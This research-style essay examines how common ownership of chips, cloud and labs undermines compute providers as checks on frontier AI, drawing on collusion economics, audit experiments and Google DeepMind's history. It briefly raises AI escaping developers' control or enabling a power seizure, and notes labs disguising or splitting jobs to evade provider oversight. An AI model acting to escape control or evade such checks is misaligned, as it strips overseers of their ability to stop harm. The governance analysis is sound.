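# Vertical integration of chips, cloud and AI labs as an obstacle to dividing authority over frontier AI

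## Dividing authority over frontier AI, and where compute fits

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Few organisations can train one. The best known of these frontier developers, loosely called labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training and running a frontier model both take compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the power they draw. Some labs belong to companies that own their compute, while others rent it from cloud providers, which own data centres and sell the use of them. The largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers, have bought stakes in labs that rent from them.

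These ties matter for proposals to limit the misuse of very capable AI by dividing authority, so that no single party can both decide on a dangerous action and supply everything needed to carry it out. A lab that decides what to train but depends on a separate supplier for compute needs that supplier's cooperation to do anything on a large scale. Under vertical integration, the common ownership of successive stages of production, the supplier is no longer a separate party. Minority stakes and long supply contracts keep the supplier separate but may make it less willing or able to object.

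The case for dividing authority over frontier AI starts with how labs use their own systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal AI systems, points out that labs already run new systems in-house, sometimes long before release, and may come to have good commercial reasons never to release the best ones. An AI system might then escape its developers' control, or a small group of people might use it to overthrow an elected government. Rules about product releases would cover neither case, since the company need never release the system. Internal use has grown a great deal since that primer appeared. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the companies now acknowledge having tens of thousands of AI agents at work internally at any given time. Any division of authority therefore has to cover how labs use their own models internally.

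A useful division of authority must also prevent a lab from going ahead without the other party's agreement; separating tasks is not enough. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping can still change the outcome. They observe that different parties already hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, but that no structure connects these powers. Companies build and decide, while outside evaluators can inspect and warn.

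### A military example

The United States once held its atomic bombs under such an arrangement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of making and keeping the bombs. The armed forces had the aircraft, so neither could deliver a bomb without the other. President Truman decided whether to use one, a power he had reserved to himself after the attacks on Japan, as The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* recounts.

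The split lasted about a decade. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, finds that it ended through a series of small decisions: some non-nuclear assemblies for training in 1950, a few complete weapons for Guam in 1951, then regular dispersals overseas. By 1961 the armed forces held about 90 per cent of some 18,000 weapons. A short official history that Belk sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser that year, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, gives much the same figure. Wellerstein attributes the change partly to the Soviet bomb, partly to later commissioners who fought less hard, and partly to engineering. Early designs had a removable nuclear core, which one body could keep while another held the rest of the weapon, but later designs sealed the core inside. He adds that the designers could have kept the parts separable if anyone had made civilian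 custody the priority.

The commission and the armed forces also answered to the same President, who could order a transfer whenever he thought national defense required it, so the commission could check the generals but hardly the President. Both weaknesses have likely counterparts in AI. A parent company may control both the lab and the data centre, and engineers may design chips, data centres and models to work together so closely that separating them later becomes expensive. A form of the arrangement survives in Europe. As NATO describes it, the United States keeps custody of the bombs it stations there, several allies contribute aircraft, and the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group is the forum for decisions.

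### Weights, compute and decisions

A set of model weights is AI's counterpart to the stored bomb. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, which encode patterns in the training data and determine what the model produces. Anyone who has the weights, the accompanying software and enough chips can run the model. Compute corresponds to the bomber, and the decision to start a training run or use a trained model corresponds to the President's order.

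A lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its main models' weights private and makes those decisions too, so it fills two of the three roles. The third, compute, often lies outside the lab. The comparison with the bomb is inexact in places. Unlike a bomb, which is in one place at a time, weights are a file that a thief or an insider can copy. A lab that rents compute also leaves its weights in somebody else's building. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes compute providers as custodians of their customers' models, responsible for the locks, guards and network defences around them but not free to look inside.

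Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sketch a much stricter division. Chips would start a very large job only after several parties, perhaps including a regulator and an independent auditor, had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. The idea is modelled on the permissive action link, a lock that requires more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues call their proposal speculative and suited only to extreme risks, and they raise two objections. Every holder of a veto gains great power and could block useful work, and nobody can vote sensibly on a training run without learning details that its developer wants to keep secret. Both objections also apply to a cloud provider that can refuse a lab, which is a cruder version of the same arrangement.

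### The layers of the industry

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers, each dependent on those beneath it. The main firms as of late 2026 are these:

| Layer | What it provides | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture), ASML (the machines TSMC needs); Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own |
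| Cloud | Data centres and the rented use of them | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud; CoreWeave and Oracle on a smaller scale |
| Models | Trained models, for in-house use or for sale | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Applications | Products that people use directly | ChatGPT, Claude Code, Google Search, Microsoft Office |

Someone who types a question into ChatGPT uses all four. The chatbot is an application that runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which the company trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

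A few firms dominate each of the three lower layers. Amazon has 29 per cent of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to Ramzanali's winter 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*. Business spending on access to models is even more concentrated. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 40 per cent of this spending, OpenAI 27 (down from half at the end of 2023) and Google 21.

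A table like this overstates the number of independent parties. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each design chips, run a cloud, offer models and own applications that use them. All three have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI. Most of the companies that could serve as a separate holder of compute therefore own all or part of a lab.

### Why compute is the candidate

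Compute is the easiest input to a frontier model to keep in separate hands. Algorithms and data are information, which nobody can recall once it leaks. Chips are physical, and a frontier cluster is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that such a cluster already contained tens of thousands of chips and consumed up to dozens of megawatts, in buildings as large as several football fields. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can.

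Advanced AI chips are also scarce. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones and relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds, and neither company can expand quickly. A lab that loses its supply therefore cannot easily replace it.

Labs need compute to run models as well as to train them. Sastry and colleagues report that most AI compute goes to running models, and a lab with tens of thousands of agents needs chips for every hour they work. That makes compute a better point of control than, say, a licence that an official inspects once, because whoever possesses the chips can withdraw them at any time, in the last resort by disconnecting the power.

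Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, so refusing to supply compute limits the scale of use more reliably than it prevents use altogether. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a given capability requires, and some specialised models are dangerous with very little. Control over compute is therefore much better suited to the risks of large training runs and mass deployment than to the risk of someone running a stolen copy on a modest cluster.

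### Four conditions for a check

Possession of the chips gives a provider the opportunity to act as a check on a lab. Whether it is one in practice depends on four conditions, and later sections test each tie between the companies against them:

1. The provider knows what the customer is using the compute for.
2. It can refuse, technically and legally.
3. It has reason to refuse when it should.
4. It can survive the consequences of refusing.

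A provider has to meet all four conditions at once, and a tie to a lab that helps with one may harm another. For instance, a parent company can probably see more of what its own lab is doing than a cloud provider can see of an outside customer's work, but if it refused the lab compute, it would be refusing part of its own company.

Heim and colleagues are fairly optimistic about how much a provider can know about its customers' computing jobs. Billing records already show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by that time and by a typical rate of utilisation gives an estimate of the operations performed. Traffic between machines and power consumption help to distinguish training a model from running one. For large jobs, Heim and colleagues think that both kinds of measurement are feasible with existing tools. However, a provider cannot tell what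 went into the training set or whether a safety test took place without reading the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to let a customer prove a chosen fact about a job without revealing anything else, might close that gap, but in 2024 it was not yet ready for the purpose. A customer can also disguise a job or split it among several providers. Even accurate measurements do not show a job's purpose, so thousands of copies of a model writing software may look the same to the provider as thousands of copies attacking a foreign network.

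For compute providers, the technical side of refusing a customer is easier than the legal side. Providers routinely shut off accounts, and they can also slow a customer down, reduce its allocation or suspend a suspicious job until they get an explanation. However, they can't single out one dangerous model and leave the rest of the account running unless they can see the customer's code or data. Providers can write safety conditions into their terms of service, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that no US authority explicitly required them to stop even a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse. Contracts can further limit a provider's freedom to refuse. Under a test proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, a stop authority is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used it or tried it out under independent observation.

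Common ownership and investment weaken a compute provider's role as a check mainly by changing its motives. Even a cloud company with no stake in its customer earns money by saying yes, so Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulators decide who gets compute and cloud companies carry out the decision. Where provider and lab are one firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", and they want rules that ensure "sufficient independence" between the two. (The next section explains why a shared financial interest weakens a supervisor.) A provider also needs to base its refusals on danger, but suppliers sometimes refuse for commercial reasons. When reports appeared that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on an Anthropic model, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and its executives said openly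 that they did not want to help a competitor. The episode, which Ramzanali and Rajan recount, took place one layer up, between a model developer and an application, but it shows that a supplier in this industry will use its power to refuse, and that commercial rivalry may be the reason.

A provider that turns away a frontier lab also loses revenue, may face a lawsuit and may lose the customer permanently. The sums are large even for hyperscalers. Amazon's cloud business brings in 66 per cent of the company's profits, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a press estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. A diversified company might absorb the loss of such a customer, but one that had borrowed to build data centres for it might not. The refusal could also achieve nothing if the lab takes its work to a competitor.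 A legal duty on every provider would ease that problem, since the lab would have nowhere else to go, but a provider acting on its own judgement has no assurance that others will refuse too.

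## Why a shared financial interest weakens a check

A supervisor who stands to gain from the success of the party it supervises has a reason to overlook problems. Economists have studied this as a problem of collusion. Their standard model comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that he published in a fuller version in 1986.

### Tirole's model

Tirole's model has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one of his examples, the principal is a government, the agent is a defence contractor and the supervisor is the defence department. In frontier AI, the public is the principal, the lab is the agent and the compute provider is a possible supervisor.

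The agent knows how much effort he makes. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends partly on luck, while the supervisor sees the outcome and some evidence of the agent's effort. In Tirole's running example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived, so the engineer can report fewer faults than he found.

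If the worker can offer the engineer nothing, the principal can get honest reports by paying the engineer the same wage whatever he reports, because he then gains nothing by lying. She ties the worker's pay to the reported faults. This leaves her as well informed as if she had inspected the parts herself, and it costs her only the engineer's wage.

A hidden payment from the worker can stop the supervising engineer from reporting faults. If a report of faults would cost the worker $100, for example, he will pay up to $100 to prevent it, and an engineer on a fixed wage is better off accepting any payment. The principal then hears of no faults, however many there are. Tirole shows that in this extreme case the supervisor is useless and the principal would not hire one. The supervisor keeps some value if the principal can later observe something related to quality and tie the supervisor's pay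 to it.

In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. To get honest reports, the principal must outbid the agent:

*supervisor's pay for reporting − supervisor's pay for silence ≥ agent's gain from silence*

The engineer in the example therefore needs a bonus of at least $100 for reporting faults. The principal could instead cut the worker's penalty to $40, which would make a $40 bonus enough, but the worker would then have less reason to take care. Either way, the possibility of collusion leaves the principal worse off, even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

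A bribe can be a favour instead of money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, and that it was very hard to get information about the workshops from them. Long relationships make such exchanges of favours easier to sustain, so Tirole concludes that vertical integration "may not be desirable". He defines vertical integration as a long-run relationship, which means his warning covers a ten-year cloud contract between separate companies as well as common ownership. He sees hiring outside consultants and rotating civil servants between posts as responses to the problem.

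An agent can also pay a supervisor not to monitor it at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this case. A cloud provider that promises a lab never to examine the lab's workloads has made a similar bargain, although it may have good reasons to keep them confidential.

When a compute provider owns shares in a lab, the shares give it the incentive that a bribe would otherwise provide. The provider gains from whatever raises the lab's value, so neither company has to make an offer or trust the other to keep a promise. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, a later paper by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, models the cost of colluding as depending partly on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervisor's information is. Shared ownership avoids most of the cost of arranging a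 secret deal.

Shareholdings are usually public, unlike the hidden payments in Tirole's model, so a principal could in theory offset them by paying the supervisor more. But governments do not pay cloud providers to supervise labs, and must therefore rely mainly on penalties.

### Splitting supervision between two bodies

Adding a second supervisor can reduce the problem even if both are self-interested. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study regulators who may accept favours from the firm they regulate. They find that dividing the tasks and means of monitoring among several such regulators can leave each with less room to collude, so it costs less to get them to report honestly.

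Suppose, for example, that a firm has two damaging facts to hide. It gains $100 if both stay hidden, $30 if one comes out and nothing if both do. A single regulator who has found both can demand up to $100 for silence, so the government must offer at least that much for an honest report.

Now suppose that two regulators each investigate a different fact and neither knows what the other has found. A regulator's silence is worth $70 to the firm if the other fact stays hidden, but only $30 if it comes out. A regulator who wants to be sure that the firm will accept can therefore ask for no more than $30. The government can outbid the firm by paying each regulator $30, or $60 in all.

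Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the assumption that regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. Given that assumption, the result holds for different firm preferences and different timings of the offers. But a regulator willing to risk rejection might demand the full $70. The two regulators must also act separately, because if they shared their findings and divided the proceeds, they would behave like one. In an earlier model by Martimort, summarised in *The regulation of interdependent markets*, duplicating regulators that a firm might capture can also improve welfare.

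For AI, the result supports giving a second body, such as a public agency, its own information about a lab and its own power to stop a job. It gives much less support for relying on two cloud companies that both own shares in the lab. Both companies would gain from staying silent and would not need to negotiate to do so, so neither would be restrained by not knowing what the other knew. Buying compute from two providers also does not split supervision if either can supply the lab alone.

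### When a provider refuses

A provider's decision comes down to comparing what it loses by refusing with what it risks by supplying. In simplified form, it refuses when

*E > L + s × D*

where *E* is the expected penalty for complying with the lab's request, meaning the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Penalties here include fines, damages and lost reputation. *L* is the profit the provider would lose on sales to the lab, *s* is the fraction of the lab it owns, and *D* is the amount by which the refusal would reduce the lab's value.

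Suppose a provider's stake in an AI lab is worth $135 billion, about the value of Microsoft's holding in OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If refusing to supply compute cuts the lab's value by 10 per cent, the provider loses $13.5 billion on its stake, in addition to any lost sales. If the provider sees a 5 per cent chance of a penalty for supplying the compute, that penalty would have to exceed $270 billion, twice the value of the stake, to outweigh the loss on the stake alone.

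The table adds an assumed $2 billion loss in profit on sales. It also includes providers that own a competing lab, which is assumed to gain $5 billion when its rival loses compute. All amounts are illustrative and in billions of dollars.

| Provider | Lost profit on sales | Loss on its stake | Gain to its own lab | Expected penalty needed for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake and no lab | 2 | 0 | 0 | More than 2 |
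| Stake in the customer | 2 | 13.5 | 0 | More than 15.5 |
| Owns a rival lab | 2 | 0 | 5 | None |
| Stake in the customer, and owns a rival lab | 2 | 13.5 | 5 | More than 10.5 |

A moderate penalty is enough to change the decision of the provider with no stake, but the provider with a stake needs one almost eight times as large. The provider that owns only a rival lab is $3 billion better off refusing, even if the job is harmless. It might describe this commercial decision as a safety decision, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

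Google resembles the provider in the last row, because it owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic. The two interests partly cancel out, but this does not make the provider a better judge. Its $10.5 billion threshold reflects the size of its investments, not how dangerous the job is.

Share ownership can also strengthen the check, because misuse might damage the lab and a shareholder would bear part of the loss. If the provider expected misuse to cost the lab 20 per cent of its value on average, its stake would lose $27 billion. That is more than the $15.5 billion cost of refusing, so the provider would refuse even without the threat of a penalty. A stake gives a provider good reason to prevent an accident or scandal that would ruin the lab. It gives the wrong incentive when the harm falls on other people, and the incentive is worst when the lab would profit from the misuse, as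 a group that used its AI systems to seize power might expect to.

In an extreme version of this benefit in Tirole's model, the supervisor does not mind risk and personally bears every gain and loss from the agent's work, so collusion does not hurt the principal. By the same reasoning, a compute provider that had to pay for all the harm its customers caused would not need to be independent of them. But no company could pay for all the harm from a coup, because its losses would stop at bankruptcy.

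These results depend heavily on the assumed 10 per cent fall in value. A brief suspension while the provider asks about a suspicious job might barely affect the lab's value, and even a large shareholder could afford it. Losing its main supplier during a long training run could reduce a lab's value by far more than 10 per cent. A stake is therefore most likely to deter a provider from the refusals that would restrain a lab most.

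### The Gujarat audit experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that a supervisor's pay affects its honesty. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence over a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

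For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

The new system changed four things. Each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat readings, with the most accurate half receiving 52,500 rupees per audit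 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

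Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly at plants in the new system, so the result cannot be due to better auditors joining it. This suggests that employing people of good character at a compute provider will not make up for bad incentives.

The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that measures how widely readings vary. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to cut back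 once auditors reported honestly.

The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also argue that the four changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings.

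Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The regulator was also unusually committed. It approved the changes being studied and was part of the research team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The most transferable finding is that a supervisor who depends on a client for income may report falsely, and that changing who selects, pays and checks the supervisor can make its reports more honest. Auditors in Gujarat reported falsely for fees of a few hundred dollars, and a cloud provider with a large stake in a lab has much more to lose by being strict.

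This remedy would be harder to apply to frontier AI. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same factory chimney again, but nobody can take a comparable reading of how dangerous a training run will be. A government could also assign auditors to factories at random, but it could hardly assign labs to data centres that way when they cost billions of dollars to build.

Gujarat's auditors also only had to report. The regulator decided how to respond, and it could order a plant's electricity cut off. In the year before the experiment, about 10 per cent of the plants lost a utility connection at least once. A compute provider acting on its own judgement would have to do both the auditor's and the regulator's jobs, and bear the cost. The arrangement Sastry and colleagues prefer is closer to Gujarat's, because it leaves the decision to regulators.

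### Independence rules for financial auditors

Financial regulation already treats share ownership as incompatible with some kinds of supervision. Under Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, an accounting firm is not independent if it has any direct investment, even a single share, in a company whose accounts it audits. The same ban applies to the people working on the audit and their immediate families. Indirect investments also count if they are material, meaning large enough to matter. The auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's findings.

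This rule applies without proof that the shares influenced an audit. Such proof would be hard to find, because an auditor may go easy on a client without any explicit agreement and perhaps without noticing. Under the same rule, Google, Amazon and Microsoft could not audit the accounts of the labs whose shares they hold.

A ban on shareholdings still leaves the auditor's fee in place, and in Gujarat the fee alone was enough to corrupt reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addressed some of this pressure on US auditors by creating a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed. A compute provider that sold its shares in a lab would likewise still earn revenue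 from the lab, which would discourage it from refusing the lab.

Accounting firms can comply with the ownership rule fairly easily. A firm that holds shares in a potential client can sell them or turn down the work, and the client can hire another auditor. A frontier lab would find it harder to replace its main cloud provider if that provider failed the same test.

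## One owner for chips, cloud and lab

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, its Gemini models, the Google Cloud data centres and the design of the chips in them, which Google calls tensor processing units, or TPUs, so the lab has no outside cloud provider to replace. Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology lists further holdings, including an electricity company and the search engine, maps, phones and browser through which people use Google's AI. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so even Nvidia has little leverage over it.

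### Who allocates the compute

Google has fewer TPUs than its divisions want. *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, describes DeepMind's researchers competing for them with Google's own products, such as Search, and with Google Cloud's paying customers, including Meta and Anthropic (a lab in which Google also invests). Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts had nearly doubled in a quarter, to more than $460 billion. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, said the company was short of compute in the near term.

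Google does refuse compute to its own people. Andrew Dai, a researcher who wanted to improve Gemini's understanding of images, left to found a company after concluding that he would never get enough chips. He recalls that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. Anna Goldie, who also left to start a company, said she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". These cases show that Google can withdraw compute from part of its lab at short notice. But it did so to make room for a large training run, the kind of job that anyone checking a lab would most need the power to stop.

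Accounts differ on whether DeepMind or Google Cloud wins the contest for chips. Pichai has said that Google's leaders concentrate on giving DeepMind what it needs to build frontier models. *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, by the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, claims that Gemini and Google Cloud used to fight desperately over chips and that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has won. Both sides answer to Pichai. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind since August 2026. According to Pichai's memo to staff, reproduced in Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, he reports directly to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

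### Who controls Alphabet

Pichai answers to a board of ten directors, himself included, and Google's two founders can choose that board if they vote together. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, Larry Page holds 27.4 per cent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 per cent. They own only about 11 per cent of the shares that carry votes, but nearly all of theirs are Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a majority of the voting power at the meeting elects the directors, so the founders' combined 52.7 per cent is enough.

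In 2026 some shareholders proposed equal votes for all shares, and others proposed changes to the board's oversight of AI. The board opposed both proposals, and both failed. It said that the whole board already oversees AI risks and that its members have enough technical knowledge to do so "without the need for prescriptive mandates".

Brin also takes part in the work. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that he has been trying to motivate Google's staff, as he did after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

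### Starting a large training run

Suppose that Kavukcuoglu wants to start the largest training run Google has ever attempted. Everyone who has to agree works for Alphabet. His team works out how many TPUs it needs and for how long. Pichai and his colleagues weigh the request against the needs of Search and Google Cloud, and if chips are short they pause smaller projects or sell less capacity to customers. Engineers then load the job onto machines in Google's data centres, where it may run for months.

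Some outsiders supply things that Google needs, and others have rights against it. Their opportunities to refuse look like this:

| Outside party | What it could refuse | Limits as a check on one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturers such as TSMC | To make more TPUs | They deliver chips well before the run, and the chips go on working afterwards |
| Electricity suppliers | Power | They do not know what a data centre is computing, and a cut would also stop other services there |
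| Google Cloud's customers | To give up capacity they have under contract | They can protect only their own share of the chips |
| Other shareholders | Their votes for directors | Page and Brin can outvote them |
| Governments | Permission to start or continue | They need a law that lets them stop the run, and they need to know about it in time |

Only a government could realistically stop a particular run at Google, and it would depend on the company for the facts. When a lab rents its compute, the lab and the cloud provider each keep records of the job, and an investigator can compare the two sets. Google holds both sets itself. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider and a lab could collude on false reports. This concern applies most strongly at Google, because a common superior can give both divisions the same instruction without their having to reach an agreement.

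### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders saw the danger of a single owner early and spent years trying to limit it. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started the company in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile of a philosopher at the lab, says the terms of the sale ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. Press reports at the time said Google had also promised an ethics board to oversee the technology, but Google never named the board's members.

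The founders then asked for a separate legal structure. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. They argued that powerful AI "shouldn’t be controlled by a single corporate entity", according to a press account quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Google answered that a separate structure made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

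ChatGPT's success the following year made the lab far more important to its parent. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, to catch up. Hassabis led the combined organisation, and Jeff Dean of Google Brain became its chief scientist. Before the merger, Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price moved with demand, and colleagues pooled their credits or borrowed those of people on holiday. DeepMind was more top-down. The forum post *Should we break up Google DeepMind* argues that the merger reduced independence and that regulators should review it even though Google already owned both labs.

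By 2026 the reported ban on military use had also ended. Huxiu writes that Google has agreed to let the US armed forces use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" and considers this a breach of the terms of the 2014 sale. The blogger thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, takes the same view and covers the resignation of Alex Turner, who had tried and failed to prevent the agreement. Google has not published the terms of sale, so outsiders cannot tell whether it broke a binding promise or merely changed a policy. Either way, nobody outside the company stepped in to enforce the original condition.

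Hassabis gave up daily charge of the lab in August 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports that nobody forced him out and that he had lost interest in the executive's role. Albergotti also observes that Google had by then reorganised to release AI products faster. The change was therefore probably not a punishment for caution, but it left the lab under someone whose job includes the consumer product.

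DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power in 2014, before they sold the company. After that Alphabet owned the shares, paid the salaries and supplied the chips, and DeepMind could ask for independence but had little to offer in return. Alphabet also had more reason to refuse as the lab became more valuable, which is when outsiders would most want a separation. Civilian custody of the atomic bomb had a similar flaw, since the President could end it at any time.

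If DeepMind's bid for independence had succeeded in 2021, it would have gained only some of the independence that dividing authority requires. As a non-profit, DeepMind would have made its own decisions but still needed Google's chips and money. Google would have been a separate compute provider with a close interest in its customer, like the cloud companies that hold stakes in labs today. The check between them would have been weak, but they would at least have been two separate parties.

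### Integration at other companies

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has acquired xAI, his AI lab. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, xAI runs on a supercomputer called Colossus 2, while SpaceX leases all of an older one, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Colossus 1 contains more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, so SpaceX, unlike Google, depends on an outside chip designer. This gives Nvidia leverage when SpaceX wants to expand, but much less over the chips SpaceX already owns.

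SpaceX also appears to have had chips to spare. Axios cites an estimate that it was using only 11 per cent of their potential, though outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from weak demand and how much from inefficiency. At Google, a manager who wants a big training run has to take chips from someone who will object. Nobody has to give up chips when a lab has idle ones, so even a refusal for commercial reasons becomes less likely.

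Meta has data centres and a lab but no large cloud business, so most of its computing serves Meta alone. It is also developing its own chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports plans to put a Meta-designed AI chip into production in September 2026 and to roughly double the company's computing capacity. A later chip, for running generative models, is due for mass deployment in late 2027. Meta also has a deal for Google's TPUs, so Google could refuse it some of the compute it uses, though Google competes with Meta and would have a motive to do so.

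Microsoft and Amazon, like Google, have their own chips, clouds and model teams. Microsoft announced its latest AI chip, Maia 200, in January 2026. Businesses spend far more on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google than on Microsoft's and Amazon's own. The in-house teams still matter for dividing authority because they are wholly owned labs, so, as with Google DeepMind, no outside company is in a position to refuse. They also give each parent a substitute for the outside lab it has invested in, and so a commercial motive to cut that lab off.

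According to IEEE ComSoc, only Google had its own AI chips, power and models in 2021. By mid-2026, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had each caught up. If this trend continues, fewer labs will depend on a separate company for compute.

### The case for a single owner

Companies have legitimate reasons to integrate, mainly efficiency. In November 2025 Amin Vahdat, a vice president at Google Cloud, told staff that Google had to increase its capacity a thousandfold in four to five years. He wanted to do this for essentially the same cost and power, "through collaboration and co-design". aggregoctt's *Google tells employees it must double capacity every 6 months* repeats a CNBC account of the meeting. Doubling every six months multiplies capacity by 256 in four years and by 1,024 in five.

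In co-design, chip engineers learn early which calculations the next model will need and fit the chip's memory, wiring and number formats to them. The model's designers choose sizes and structures that the chip handles well. Colleagues in one company can exchange these plans without worrying that a supplier will pass them to a competitor. Google says its recent Ironwood TPU is much more energy-efficient than its predecessors, according to Techzine's *Internal pressure at Google*.

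Co-design may not require a single owner. Anthropic uses TPUs without belonging to Google, and separate companies can share designs under contract. Integration has not guaranteed the best models either. In August 2026 Albergotti put Gemini roughly six months behind the leaders at writing code, and several researchers who left Google told Bloomberg that they had better access to compute at their own start-ups. Efficiency is a strong reason for chip and model designers to work closely together, but doing so would also make them harder to separate later.

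A single owner may also protect model weights better. If a lab rents its compute, a thief can target the staff and systems of either the lab or the cloud provider, while integration leaves only one organisation to target. How much this reduces the risk is uncertain, since a company of Google's size has many employees, and one careless or disloyal insider may be enough. Integration also reduces the number of outsiders who might notice and report misuse.

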